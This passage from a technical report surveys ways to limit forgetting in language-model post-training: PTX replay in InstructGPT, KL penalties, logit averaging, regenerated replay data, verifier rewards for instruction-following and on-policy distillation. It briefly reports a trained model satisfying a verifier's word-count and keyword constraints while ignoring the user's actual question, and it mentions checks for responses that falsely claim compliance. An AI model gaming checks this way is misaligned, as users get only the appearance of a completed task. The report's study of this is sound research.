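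$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

The left bracket contains the reward and the KL penalty, both computed on the model's own responses to customer prompts. The KL weight $\beta$ was 0.02, and the reference was the SFT model. The replay term on the right uses a passage $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, with no prompt or reward. It trains the model to predict the passage's tokens, as in pretraining. The replay weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

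In each iteration the model answered 512 prompts, and the training program split these episodes (one prompt and one response each) into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch it computed the PPO gradient, then the gradient on the pretraining passages, multiplied the second by 27.8, and updated the model once with the sum. OpenAI drew eight passages for every episode, or 512 per minibatch. The whole run of 256,000 episodes used about 31,000 different prompts and roughly two million passages.

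Using more passages per episode makes the replay gradient less noisy, while raising the replay weight makes it stronger. With four passages per episode and the same weight, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Labelers gave better ratings to models from some preliminary runs with 32 passages, but those runs took several times as long. Eight was a compromise, though it still doubled the training time compared with PPO alone.

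Replay began before reinforcement learning, in the SFT stage that produced the starting model for PPO. That stage ran for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also tried 0% and 50%, and 10% gave the best result after PPO, although the choice made little difference overall.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), like Chen and colleagues, represents a language model in simplified form as two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new, with training adjusting the share of probability on each. SFT on new data alone drives the old share to zero. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is old, the old share settles at exactly $\lambda$. Replay therefore changes how much old behaviour remains at the end of training, not just how quickly it is lost. The exact figure should not carry over to a real language model, because the prompt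 usually indicates which behaviour to use and the model need not divide its probability between them.

### What replay recovered in InstructGPT

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, unlike a zero-shot prompt.

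| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French–English translation, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| TruthfulQA, QA prompt and instruction (share true) | 0.438 | 0.944 | 0.610 |

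Replay recovered all of the lost few-shot performance on SQuADv2, about three-quarters of it on DROP, and about two-thirds of the loss in translation. On HellaSwag, the model trained with replay scored higher than GPT-3. On zero-shot DROP, however, PPO-ptx recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. A separate SFT baseline that never went through PPO scored 15.79 on this test, so much of the loss probably came from supervised training on demonstrations.

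Some of the drops in score may also come from a change in style. F1 compares the words of a response with those of a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences can lose points even if it understands the passage as well as before. In that case, replay would help by restoring short answers. The scores are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

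Replay also has a less noticed drawback on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common falsehoods. In the version shown in the table, the prompt contains six sample questions with answers and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. PPO raised the share of true answers from 0.438 to 0.944, but PPO with replay (PPO-ptx) raised it only to 0.610. Most of the difference between the two came from false answers in place of informative true ones, as the share of answers that were both true and informative was 0.588 with PPO and 0.315 with PPO-ptx. Less frequent abstention can explain only a smaller part, because "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, and the share of such answers was 0.356 with PPO and 0.295 with PPO-ptx.

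The size of this drop depends heavily on the prompt. With the sample questions alone, the share of true answers fell only from 0.755 to 0.712. With the instruction alone, it fell from 0.879 to 0.815, while the share of answers both true and informative rose from 0.382 to 0.494. But the large drop under the combined prompt appeared at all three model sizes. The smallest model fell from 0.807 to 0.322, slightly below the original GPT-3 of that size, which scored 0.335.

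This pattern makes sense if replay pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, good or bad. Web text contains many popular falsehoods, and the replay loss trains the model to predict them. Results on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, fit this reading. CrowS-Pairs measures how evenly a model divides probability between two versions of a sentence that mention different social groups, with a higher score meaning a more even split. PPO scored 0.326, while PPO-ptx scored 0.413, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.410.

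None of this shows that replay preserves instruction-following. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions, and the replayed text protected what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. A reasoning model trained on mathematics has already learned to follow instructions in earlier post-training, and the new reward may damage that ability. The choice of replay data matters more here than the form of the loss. Ordinary web pages rarely contain a request followed by a response that obeys it, so replaying them would exercise instruction-following only weakly.

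InstructGPT shows that replay need not undo the instruction-following learned through reinforcement. Adding replay barely changed how often labelers preferred the model's outputs, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts written for the original GPT-3. The final model still struggled to follow several explicit constraints at once, and to write a summary in a set number of sentences, a request much like the photosynthesis prompt earlier in this report.

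### The trade-off between reward and old skills

Ouyang and colleagues varied the replay weight on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A weight of 20 or more reversed the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, but the reward on held-out prompts fell as the weight rose. They chose 27.8 because it worked reasonably well at all three model sizes. Human ratings of the outputs hardly changed with the exact value.

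A toy case shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose a model has a single parameter $t$. Its expected reward is $\sigma(t)$ and its old skill is $\sigma(2-t)$, where $\sigma$ is the function used earlier to map any number to between 0 and 1. At $t=0$, the reward is 0.50 and the skill 0.88. Raising $t$ improves the reward and weakens the skill. Without replay, training keeps raising $t$, so the reward approaches 1 and the skill approaches 0. With a replay weight $g$, training instead maximises

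$$\sigma(t)+g\log\sigma(2-t),$$

and stops where the two gradients cancel:

$$\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)=g\,\big(1-\sigma(2-t)\big).$$

The left side is the reward's effect on the update, which weakens as the reward approaches its maximum. The right side is the effect of the replay loss, which grows as the model gets worse at the old skill.

| Replay weight $g$ | Best $t$ | Reward | Old skill |
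|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

The replay term is a logarithm that falls without limit as the skill approaches zero, so even a small weight keeps some of the skill. But once $g$ exceeds about 7.4, the replay gradient is stronger than the reward gradient at every value of $t$, so training lowers $t$ indefinitely and the reward falls towards zero.

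*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes the first Qwen models, reports milder forms of both problems. A replay weight that was too large "considerably" impeded learning from the reward model, while one that was too small hardly reduced the alignment tax. The Qwen developers also found that replay worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data, which is consistent with OpenAI's ratio of eight to one.

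With one parameter, any gain in reward has to come out of the old skill. A real model has billions of parameters and can often find a direction that improves both. Let $a$ be the gradient of the reward and $b$ the gradient of the replay term. A small step of size $\eta$ along $a+\gamma b$ changes the two by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{reward}}\approx\eta\left(\|a\|^2+\gamma\,a\cdot b\right),\qquad \Delta_{\text{replay}}\approx\eta\left(a\cdot b+\gamma\,\|b\|^2\right).$$

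If $a\cdot b$ is zero or positive, the gradients do not conflict and any positive weight lets both quantities rise. If it is negative, they conflict, and both still rise as long as

$$\frac{-a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}<\gamma<\frac{\|a\|^2}{-a\cdot b}.$$

Suppose the replay gradient is a tenth the length of the reward gradient and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Any replay weight between 5 and 20 then improves both the reward and the old skill. Below 5 the model still loses the old skill, and above 20 the reward falls. The range narrows as the angle approaches 180 degrees and vanishes when the gradients point in opposite directions, as they always do in the toy example.

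The calculation also shows that replay's influence relative to the reward depends on the size of each gradient as well as the weight, so a weight of 27.8 does not make replay 28 times as influential. The gradient sizes depend on the scale of the rewards and on how the program averages over tokens, so another developer could not simply copy the number. Real training is more complicated because both gradients are noisy estimates and OpenAI's optimiser, Adam, rescales the update for each parameter.

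There is little direct evidence on how often the two gradients conflict in language models. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) measured how far the parameters moved in separate SFT and reinforcement runs. SFT moved them much further in every layer, and the paper proposes that SFT overwrites what reinforcement has taught. It adds that the reverse might happen if reinforcement made the larger updates. But these distances don't show whether the two methods moved the parameters in conflicting directions. A direct test would measure the angle between the gradients during a combined run. OpenAI's weight sweep provides only indirect evidence. Reward fell at higher weights, as it would if the gradients conflicted, but this doesn't show how they were aligned at any one step.

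Replay can make optimisation easier even when it lowers the reward somewhat. In OpenAI's experiments with the two smaller models, every PPO run without replay diverged when the learning rate exceeded about $8\times10^{-6}$. Runs with replay were less sensitive to the learning rate. But replay did not prevent forgetting permanently. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below them.

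### Replay compared with a stronger KL penalty

Strengthening the KL penalty, which already discourages the model from changing, did not successfully replace replay when Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed replay and raised the KL weight in steps up to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. The KL penalty's reference model was the original GPT-3, so the failure was not due to anchoring the model to an SFT model that had already lost some ability.

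Adding a second parameter to the toy case shows why this could happen. The reward is still $\sigma(t)$, but the old skill is now $\sigma(2-t+s)$, so $s$ affects only the skill. Replay can raise $s$ until the skill recovers, without lowering the reward. A KL penalty measured on the reward's prompts depends only on $t$, so it gives no gradient for $s$ and can protect the skill only by limiting how far $t$ rises, which also limits the reward.

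*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises GRPO on the same grounds and adds that GRPO's KL term mainly serves to prevent over-optimisation of the reward. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on a series of tasks still caused severe forgetting in vision-language models (which accept images as well as text).

The Qwen developers found that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on tests specific to code or mathematics. This conflicts with OpenAI's results on SQuADv2 and DROP, which are also reading tests. The two teams used different models and reward models, and the Qwen developers limit their claim to one particular reward model. The strength of penalty a developer needs may depend on how far the reward pushes the model from its earlier behaviour.

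Not every reinforcement run incurs an alignment tax. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Anthropic found that reinforcement on human preferences lowered the benchmark scores of small models but raised nearly all of them for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, without any pretraining data in the updates. Scale alone can't explain the difference from InstructGPT, whose largest model had 175 billion parameters and still lost benchmark performance. Developers therefore have reason to measure any drop in scores before adding a remedy.

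The KL penalty is still needed with replay. When OpenAI used both, human ratings were poor at KL weights of 0 and 2, and best at 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty keeps the model's answers in the region where the reward model is reliable. Replaying pretraining passages cannot do this, because they contain little information about how the model should answer a customer.

A developer can also combine features of both methods by applying a penalty directly to the prompts for an old skill. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), that skill was following instructions. The method trains a language model as an agent and also prompts it to carry out auxiliary tasks, such as refining a proposed action. Training does not reward these tasks, and the model got steadily worse at following the instructions for them. In every run, the agent's score eventually collapsed to zero.

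The researchers added two losses that penalised divergence from the initial model on those auxiliary tasks. This prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training didn't improve final performance much, so their standard method leaves the losses out and stops early. Early stopping may be the simpler protection for a developer who needs only a short run, but it is less useful to one who expects the reward to keep rising for a long time.

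### Replay losses in recent models

The name "PTX" now also covers losses on data that was not used in pretraining. Developers who start from a published model often cannot access its pretraining data, so *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes the PTX loss on its SFT dataset. The objective has the same form, but the model now trains on responses to instructions, which may help more with instruction-following than web text would, but less with translation or general knowledge.

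*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the use of such a loss at much larger scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with reinforcement on mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and other tasks. For each prompt the model generates several responses, and the reinforcement loss averages

$$\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

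where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt and $\tau$ controls the size of the change. For a response that beats the average, the loss is smallest when the model has raised its probability by a factor of $\exp((r-\bar r)/\tau)$. The comparison policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the one that generated the responses, so the term, like PPO's clip, limits each move but not the total drift.

Moonshot added a PTX term, computed on hand-selected, high-quality samples, to this loss. Moonshot says the term is meant to avoid forgetting valuable data and to reduce overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement tasks. This purpose is broader than OpenAI's, because the samples may teach good behaviour on tasks the reward doesn't cover as well as preserve the model's existing abilities.

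The report says that the addition substantially improved generalisation across domains. Its description of the term doesn't include the replay weight, the dataset size or a comparison with a run without the term, so the claim is hard to assess. Kimi K2's instruction-following scores can't show how much the term helped, because Moonshot also rewarded instruction-following directly. Programs checked constraints such as length, another model judged the subtler ones, and a further check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Kimi K2 is good evidence that a leading developer considered a PTX loss worth using, but it provides little evidence of how much the loss helps.

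Some later developers appear to handle the problem by splitting the training among several models. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, released in 2026, describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning that trains nine separate experts for different domains and levels of effort. In the final stage, on-policy distillation, a single model trains on its own responses with the experts as teachers. A mathematics expert need not stay good at everything else if other experts supply those skills, so its reinforcement run has less need for replay. Developers could still add a PTX loss, however, and the final stage still has to combine the skills without losing any.

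*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, also describes separate experts for knowledge work, tool use, search, reasoning and instruction-following. Its table of reinforcement settings lists learning rates, penalties for tool calls and bonuses for varied output, but no weight for a supervised loss. This suggests that the developers did not use one, though the omission is not firm proof.

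*TSRL* (2026), a method for training agents on one task after another, adds a supervised signal only when the state of training triggers it, then fades the signal out. The signal therefore doesn't have to compete with the reward throughout the run. However, the trigger must detect forgetting early enough, whereas a loss applied at every update protects the replayed skills without any detection.

Some likelihood terms added to a preference or reward objective are not replay losses. *PretrainRL* (2026) aims to correct factual errors by training a model to prefer true statements to false ones, and adds a term that raises the probability of the true statements. According to the paper, this also maintains core language abilities. But the term uses the same new answers that the preference loss already favours, so it doesn't rehearse older material. It may limit drift, but testing this method would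 not show whether replay works.

### Averaging with a frozen SFT model

Both replay and the KL penalty act on the parameters of a single model. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging*, instead keep the SFT model permanently and average its logits with those of the model being trained. They are concerned that an SFT model may format its answers well but reason badly, so that a KL penalty towards it preserves the bad reasoning along with the formatting.

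At each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. The method mixes the two sets of logits:

$$z_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,z_\theta+\alpha\,z_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The mixture generates the rollouts, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format. GRPO updates only the trainable model, with no KL penalty, while the SFT model stays frozen. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$.

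Averaging the two models' logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the result. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0002, the geometric mean is 0.01, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.25. A very low probability from either model can therefore nearly rule out a token. Gan and Zhu illustrate the benefit with a problem about the radius of a circle. The SFT model made an algebra mistake and put the wrong answer, 6, in the required box. The trained model worked out the correct answer, 5, but never boxed it. The mixture found the correct answer and boxed it.

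Gan and Zhu tested the method on MATH, MMLU and a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all nine combinations of dataset and model size, the mixture matched or beat GRPO with a KL penalty, which started from the SFT model. They also ran the mixture's two models separately on 200 problems per combination. The SFT model used the right format more often in eight of the nine combinations, and the trained model gave correct, properly formatted answers more often in eight. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, 95.0% of the SFT model's responses had the right format and 59.0% were also correct, compared with 90.5% and 76.5% for the trained model.

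The reinforced model started without SFT on this format and was always paired with a model that could supply it, so training put less pressure on it to learn the format. These figures therefore don't show that reinforcement destroyed its formatting. Some of the gain also comes from combining two models. On 500 of the school problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none before reinforcement because it never used the required template. The SFT model solved 39.8%, and an equal mixture of the two solved 55.6%, again without reinforcement. A fair comparison with GRPO would therefore need to let the GRPO model benefit from averaging too.

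The argument against the KL penalty is also weaker than it looks at the setting Gan and Zhu tested, a KL weight of $\beta=0.01$. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so it does carry over the SFT model's preferences. But at this $\beta$, a reward of 1 multiplies the relative probability of a correct response by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, so the optimal policy would give almost no probability to the SFT model's wrong answers. The penalty may still slow learning in a run that stops well short of the optimum, and Gan and Zhu acknowledge that their explanation may not account for the whole difference.

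The mixture still inherits some of the SFT model's faults. With equal weights, if the SFT model scores a wrong token three logits above the right one, the trainable model has to score the right token more than three logits above the wrong one to correct the error. The reported accuracy is also the mixture's, so a developer who wants it has to run both models for every token after deployment. Replay requires extra compute during training but leaves only one model to run.

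Experiments so far show only that the method can preserve a single answer template on problems where the reward requires that template. They have not tested it on the varied constraints of IFEval, or in a run where the reward does not depend on format.

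## Choosing the replay data, and alternatives to replay

A replay loss protects only the skills its data exercises. OpenAI could replay pretraining text because it had trained GPT-3 itself. A developer who downloads a finished assistant and trains it on mathematics often has no access to its original training data, and may care more about preserving its ability to follow length limits than its ability to translate. The table compares the main options.

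| Replay data | What it mainly protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | General knowledge, reading, translation | Contains few requests with responses that obey them; developers rarely publish it |
| Original instruction demonstrations | The formats and constraints the model first learned | Often unpublished; may be worse than what the model now writes |
| Instructions and answers regenerated from the model | The mix of tasks behind the model's earlier training | Covers only requests the model readily generates; answers can carry its errors |
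| The model's own earlier outputs on chosen prompts | Whatever those prompts ask for | Misses skills the prompts leave out; cannot improve on the earlier model |

### Pretraining text and original demonstrations

Pretraining sets are so large that a replay sample covers very little of them. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as new training data, which was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. On two of three benchmarks, replay did worse than averaging the model's weights from before and after training, a method described below.

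Original demonstrations are a better match for instruction-following, since they consist of requests and responses. Few developers release them, but NVIDIA published the post-training data for its Nemotron 3 models, and a later project, Jupiter-N, replayed part of it. Developers who have the demonstrations should still use them with care. Many assistants go through reinforcement learning after SFT, so raising the probability of the old demonstrations may pull the model back towards how it answered before reinforcement learning.

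### Data regenerated from the model

A developer without the original data can use the model to generate a substitute. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. They repeated this to collect 100,000 instructions. For each instruction, Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers and scored all nine. The answer with the highest average score went into the replay set.

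Ding and Wang trained on a mix of 83% regenerated data and 17% medical questions and answers, and compared it with mixes that used each of eight public instruction datasets in the same proportion. The choice of dataset barely affected instruction-following. The IFEval score was 81.0% before training, 81.9% with the regenerated data and between 80.4% and 82.7% with the public sets. The choice mattered much more for hard mathematics problems, where accuracy stayed at 23.3% with the regenerated data but fell to about 15.5% with three of the public sets. Ding and Wang attribute this to the instructions, because the regenerated set contained a large share of mathematics, coding and reasoning, while many public sets consist mostly of ordinary conversation.

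A simpler version supports that explanation. It used one unfiltered answer per instruction, written by Llama itself, and the mathematics score was still 23.1%. But no run omitted replay, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten without it. The learning rate was also low and the main results include no medical score, so the model may have kept its old skills partly because it learned little.

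The developer can instead take real prompts and have the model answer them before training begins. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did this when it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). The prompts came from Tülu 3, an open set of chat and instruction data. Mixtures with at least 30% of these conversations preserved most of the model's instruction-following, but no mixture kept its original score on the IFEval benchmark. Answers from Qwen3-8B preserved instruction-following better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which suggests that replay works better with answers the model would have given itself.

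The mathematics explains both the appeal and the limit of this data. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. On a replay prompt $x$, the average SFT loss on its own unfiltered answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

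The entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the loss is lowest when the model hasn't changed. Its average gradient is zero at the start and pulls the model back only after other training has changed it. In effect, the replay loss is a KL penalty on the prompts for old skills.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on only its own answers, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Each finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model a little, and the stored answers then no longer quite match the model's new distribution. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that samples from the initial model do not by themselves prevent forgetting.

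### Evidence that familiar data causes less forgetting

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest comparison of data sources, in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They cut photographs into nine squares, shuffled them and trained vision-language models to restore the order, a task on which the models initially scored 0%. They trained one copy with GRPO, had it solve the training puzzles and kept the correct responses, about 65% of the total. They then ran SFT on separate copies of the original model, each with one of three datasets: these correct responses, explanations that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer, or the answers alone.

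A repeat of the experiment used text-only models and mathematics problems. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, in percent. RefCOCO tests an older skill, locating a described object in an image.

| Training | Jigsaw puzzles | RefCOCO | New mathematics task | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 32.1 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 49.3 | 80.5 |
| SFT on GRPO rollouts | 81 | 81.4 | 53.4 | 80.0 |
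| SFT on GPT-4o explanations | 78 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 64.4 |
| SFT on bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 57.2 |

SFT on the rollouts taught both tasks at least as well as GRPO and barely lowered the IFEval score, whereas SFT on GPT-4o's explanations lowered it by 16 points. The RefCOCO score still fell by nearly nine points after SFT on the rollouts, so familiar data reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Some of the largest losses came from changes in answer format. After SFT on bare answers, the model often replied to RefCOCO questions with a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of the labelled coordinates the test requires.

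Zhang and colleagues found that the original model assigned higher probability to the rollouts than to GPT-4o's explanations. They connect this with forgetting through a symmetry. A small training step of size $\eta$ on example $u$ changes the log probability of example $v$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v),$$

and swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same number. If earlier training on old material made the rollouts more likely, then training on the rollouts should also support the old material. The symmetry holds for one step from the same parameters, so extending it to the whole of pretraining requires the product of gradients to stay roughly stable. A text can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the skill at risk.

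Rollouts from a model that failed at most of the puzzles also worked. In another test, Zhang and colleagues stopped GRPO after one pass through the puzzles, when accuracy was still below 5%, and attached the correct answers to the model's reasoning. SFT on these texts gave similar puzzle accuracy and retention. This suggests that the familiar wording mattered more than the quality of the reasoning, much of which must have led to a wrong answer.

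Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (*TMS*; Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) obtains familiar data without any reward. The developer first runs ordinary SFT and saves ten checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint then answers every training prompt. Finally, a fresh copy of the original model trains on randomly chosen answers from these checkpoints, using the original demonstration instead a quarter of the time.

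When Khan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, ordinary SFT lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 80.5% to 42.7%, while TMS left it at 79.2% and GRPO at 80.2%. When they trained on IFEval, TMS raised the IFEval score from 60.6% to 72.0% and GRPO raised it to 70.9%, but they measured these scores on the training prompts.

Closeness to the original model does not explain the whole result. SFT on the original model's own answers, presumably the most familiar data, left the ARC-Challenge score at 51.8%, and SFT on answers from the final checkpoint left it at 45.2%. Khan and colleagues conclude that mixing answers from different checkpoints is essential. Since each baseline used a single checkpoint, the benefit could also come from showing the model varied answers to each prompt.

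Their explanation of the forgetting is less convincing than the scores. They propose that the model forgets as it drifts away from fixed demonstrations, and such drift should raise the loss on held-out demonstrations. In their example with a smaller Qwen model, that loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. But the ARC-Challenge score had already dropped from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000, and it lost only another seven points by step 5,000. About two-thirds of the forgetting therefore happened while the held-out loss was still falling.

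Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, tested replay in a much larger model, training NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. For replay, the mixture included 15,000 of NVIDIA's original instruction examples and about 10,000 responses that Nemotron had generated. Together they made up 22% of the examples but only about a tenth of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were very long.

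The IFEval score stayed at 90.2% with reasoning on and rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with it off. These scores are encouraging, but Drayson reports no 120-billion-parameter run without replay. The training also used LoRA, which limits how far the model can change because it adjusts small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

Drayson compared runs with and without self-generated replay on a 4-billion-parameter model, but also changed other settings between runs. The IFEval score was 88.7% before training, 86.1% after training without replay and 88.2% after training with it. The difference between the two trained models is about 11 of the test's 541 prompts. The school mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it, so replaying chats and instructions did not visibly help with mathematics.

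### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All of these are SFT experiments. The jigsaw and TMS studies varied the data for the new task and did not replay old data. Reinforcement fine-tuning already trains on new-task responses from the current model, so it gets this benefit without replay.

The advice about where replay answers come from should carry over. Demonstrations in an unfamiliar style produce a gradient from the first update, even if the model has forgotten nothing, and this gradient can compete with the reward. Unfiltered answers from the starting model produce almost no gradient until reinforcement learning changes how the model responds to those prompts. The choice of prompts also matters, as the mathematics scores in the studies by Ding and Wang and by Drayson show. A developer who wants the model to keep following instructions about word limits and bullet points should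 replay prompts that contain such instructions.

A 22% or 30% share of an SFT dataset is little help in choosing the replay weight $\gamma$, because the right value depends on the sizes of the two gradients. The experiments also do not show how much replay would help during reinforcement learning. It may help less than in SFT, because reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting.

### Rewarding instruction-following with a verifier

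A developer can replace answer replay with instruction prompts in the reinforcement mix and have a program check the responses. The training signal then depends on what the model currently gets wrong. For a prompt that sets a word limit, the group of rollouts produces no gradient when they all comply, so it cannot interfere with learning mathematics. If some rollouts start to exceed the limit, the group produces a gradient that discourages this.

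This works only while the model still succeeds sometimes. *VerIF* (2025) measured how often two SFT-trained models could follow every instruction in an IFEval prompt. The success rate was more than 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one, which leaves plenty of correct responses for reinforcement learning to reward.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a full training procedure of this kind in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They added up to five or six constraints to each of a set of ordinary requests from the Tülu 3 data. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, and contradictory combinations were excluded. The model generated 16 responses per prompt, and GRPO rewarded each response with the weighted sum of the constraints it met. This gives partial credit, so a group of responses can provide a signal even if none of them meets every constraint.

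They created IFBench to test whether the skill extended beyond the constraints used in training. It has 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model raised IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2% and IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6%. The model therefore learned something general, but practice on the same types of constraint still gave it much higher scores. Models also did worse on IFEval if the training constraints had used a different range of numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20.

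The procedure also shows that a model can both reason at length and follow instructions when the reward covers both. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B from its pretrained state with a prompt format that encouraged reasoning. It scored 54.1% on IFBench, nearly ten points above the Tülu model descended from the same Llama model, but four points below it on IFEval. The runs also differed in their starting point and maximum response length.

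The main weakness is that a model can satisfy the verifier and neglect the request. One prompt asked for the most profitable price in a flower shop, and required at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and ignored the pricing question. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses another model to judge the general quality of responses, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points.

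Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this problem with a reward model. A response that earned a reward from the verifier gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost 0.5 points otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval reached only 86.1% and IFBench only 30%, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. A developer who wants to preserve an assistant's existing behaviour may still prefer this result.

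These experiments trained on instructions alone, and the study leaves combining them with mathematics to future work. Kimi K2's developers rewarded both in one run, but published no comparison that isolates the effect. The approach also requires extra rollouts, and it cannot directly protect qualities such as tact that no program can check.

### On-policy distillation from an earlier model

On-policy distillation uses another model as the judge and scores every token. The current model, called the student, writes a response. A teacher model reads it and calculates the probability it would have given to each token in the same position. The training program then applies a policy gradient update with the advantage

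$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. To restore a lost skill, the developer uses an earlier version of the same model as the teacher.

In response to the request for an explanation of photosynthesis in exactly three sentences, the student might write three and then begin a fourth with a word it gives a probability of 0.4. If the earlier model gives that word a probability of 0.02, the word's advantage is $\log(0.02/0.4)$, or about −3. This penalty applies to the word that breaks the rule, whereas GRPO with a sentence counter as the reward would penalize every token in the response.

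The distillation update, averaged over the student's responses, reduces $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$. GRPO's KL penalty uses the same quantity, but here the developer can measure it on prompts for the old skill, without a reward. Replay of the earlier model's answers reduces the divergence in the other direction, and it trains on a fixed set of texts, whereas distillation corrects the student's current mistakes.

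Thinking Machines Lab tested this on the Qwen3-8B model it had trained on company documents. The distillation stage used Tülu 3 prompts and the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% replayed chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

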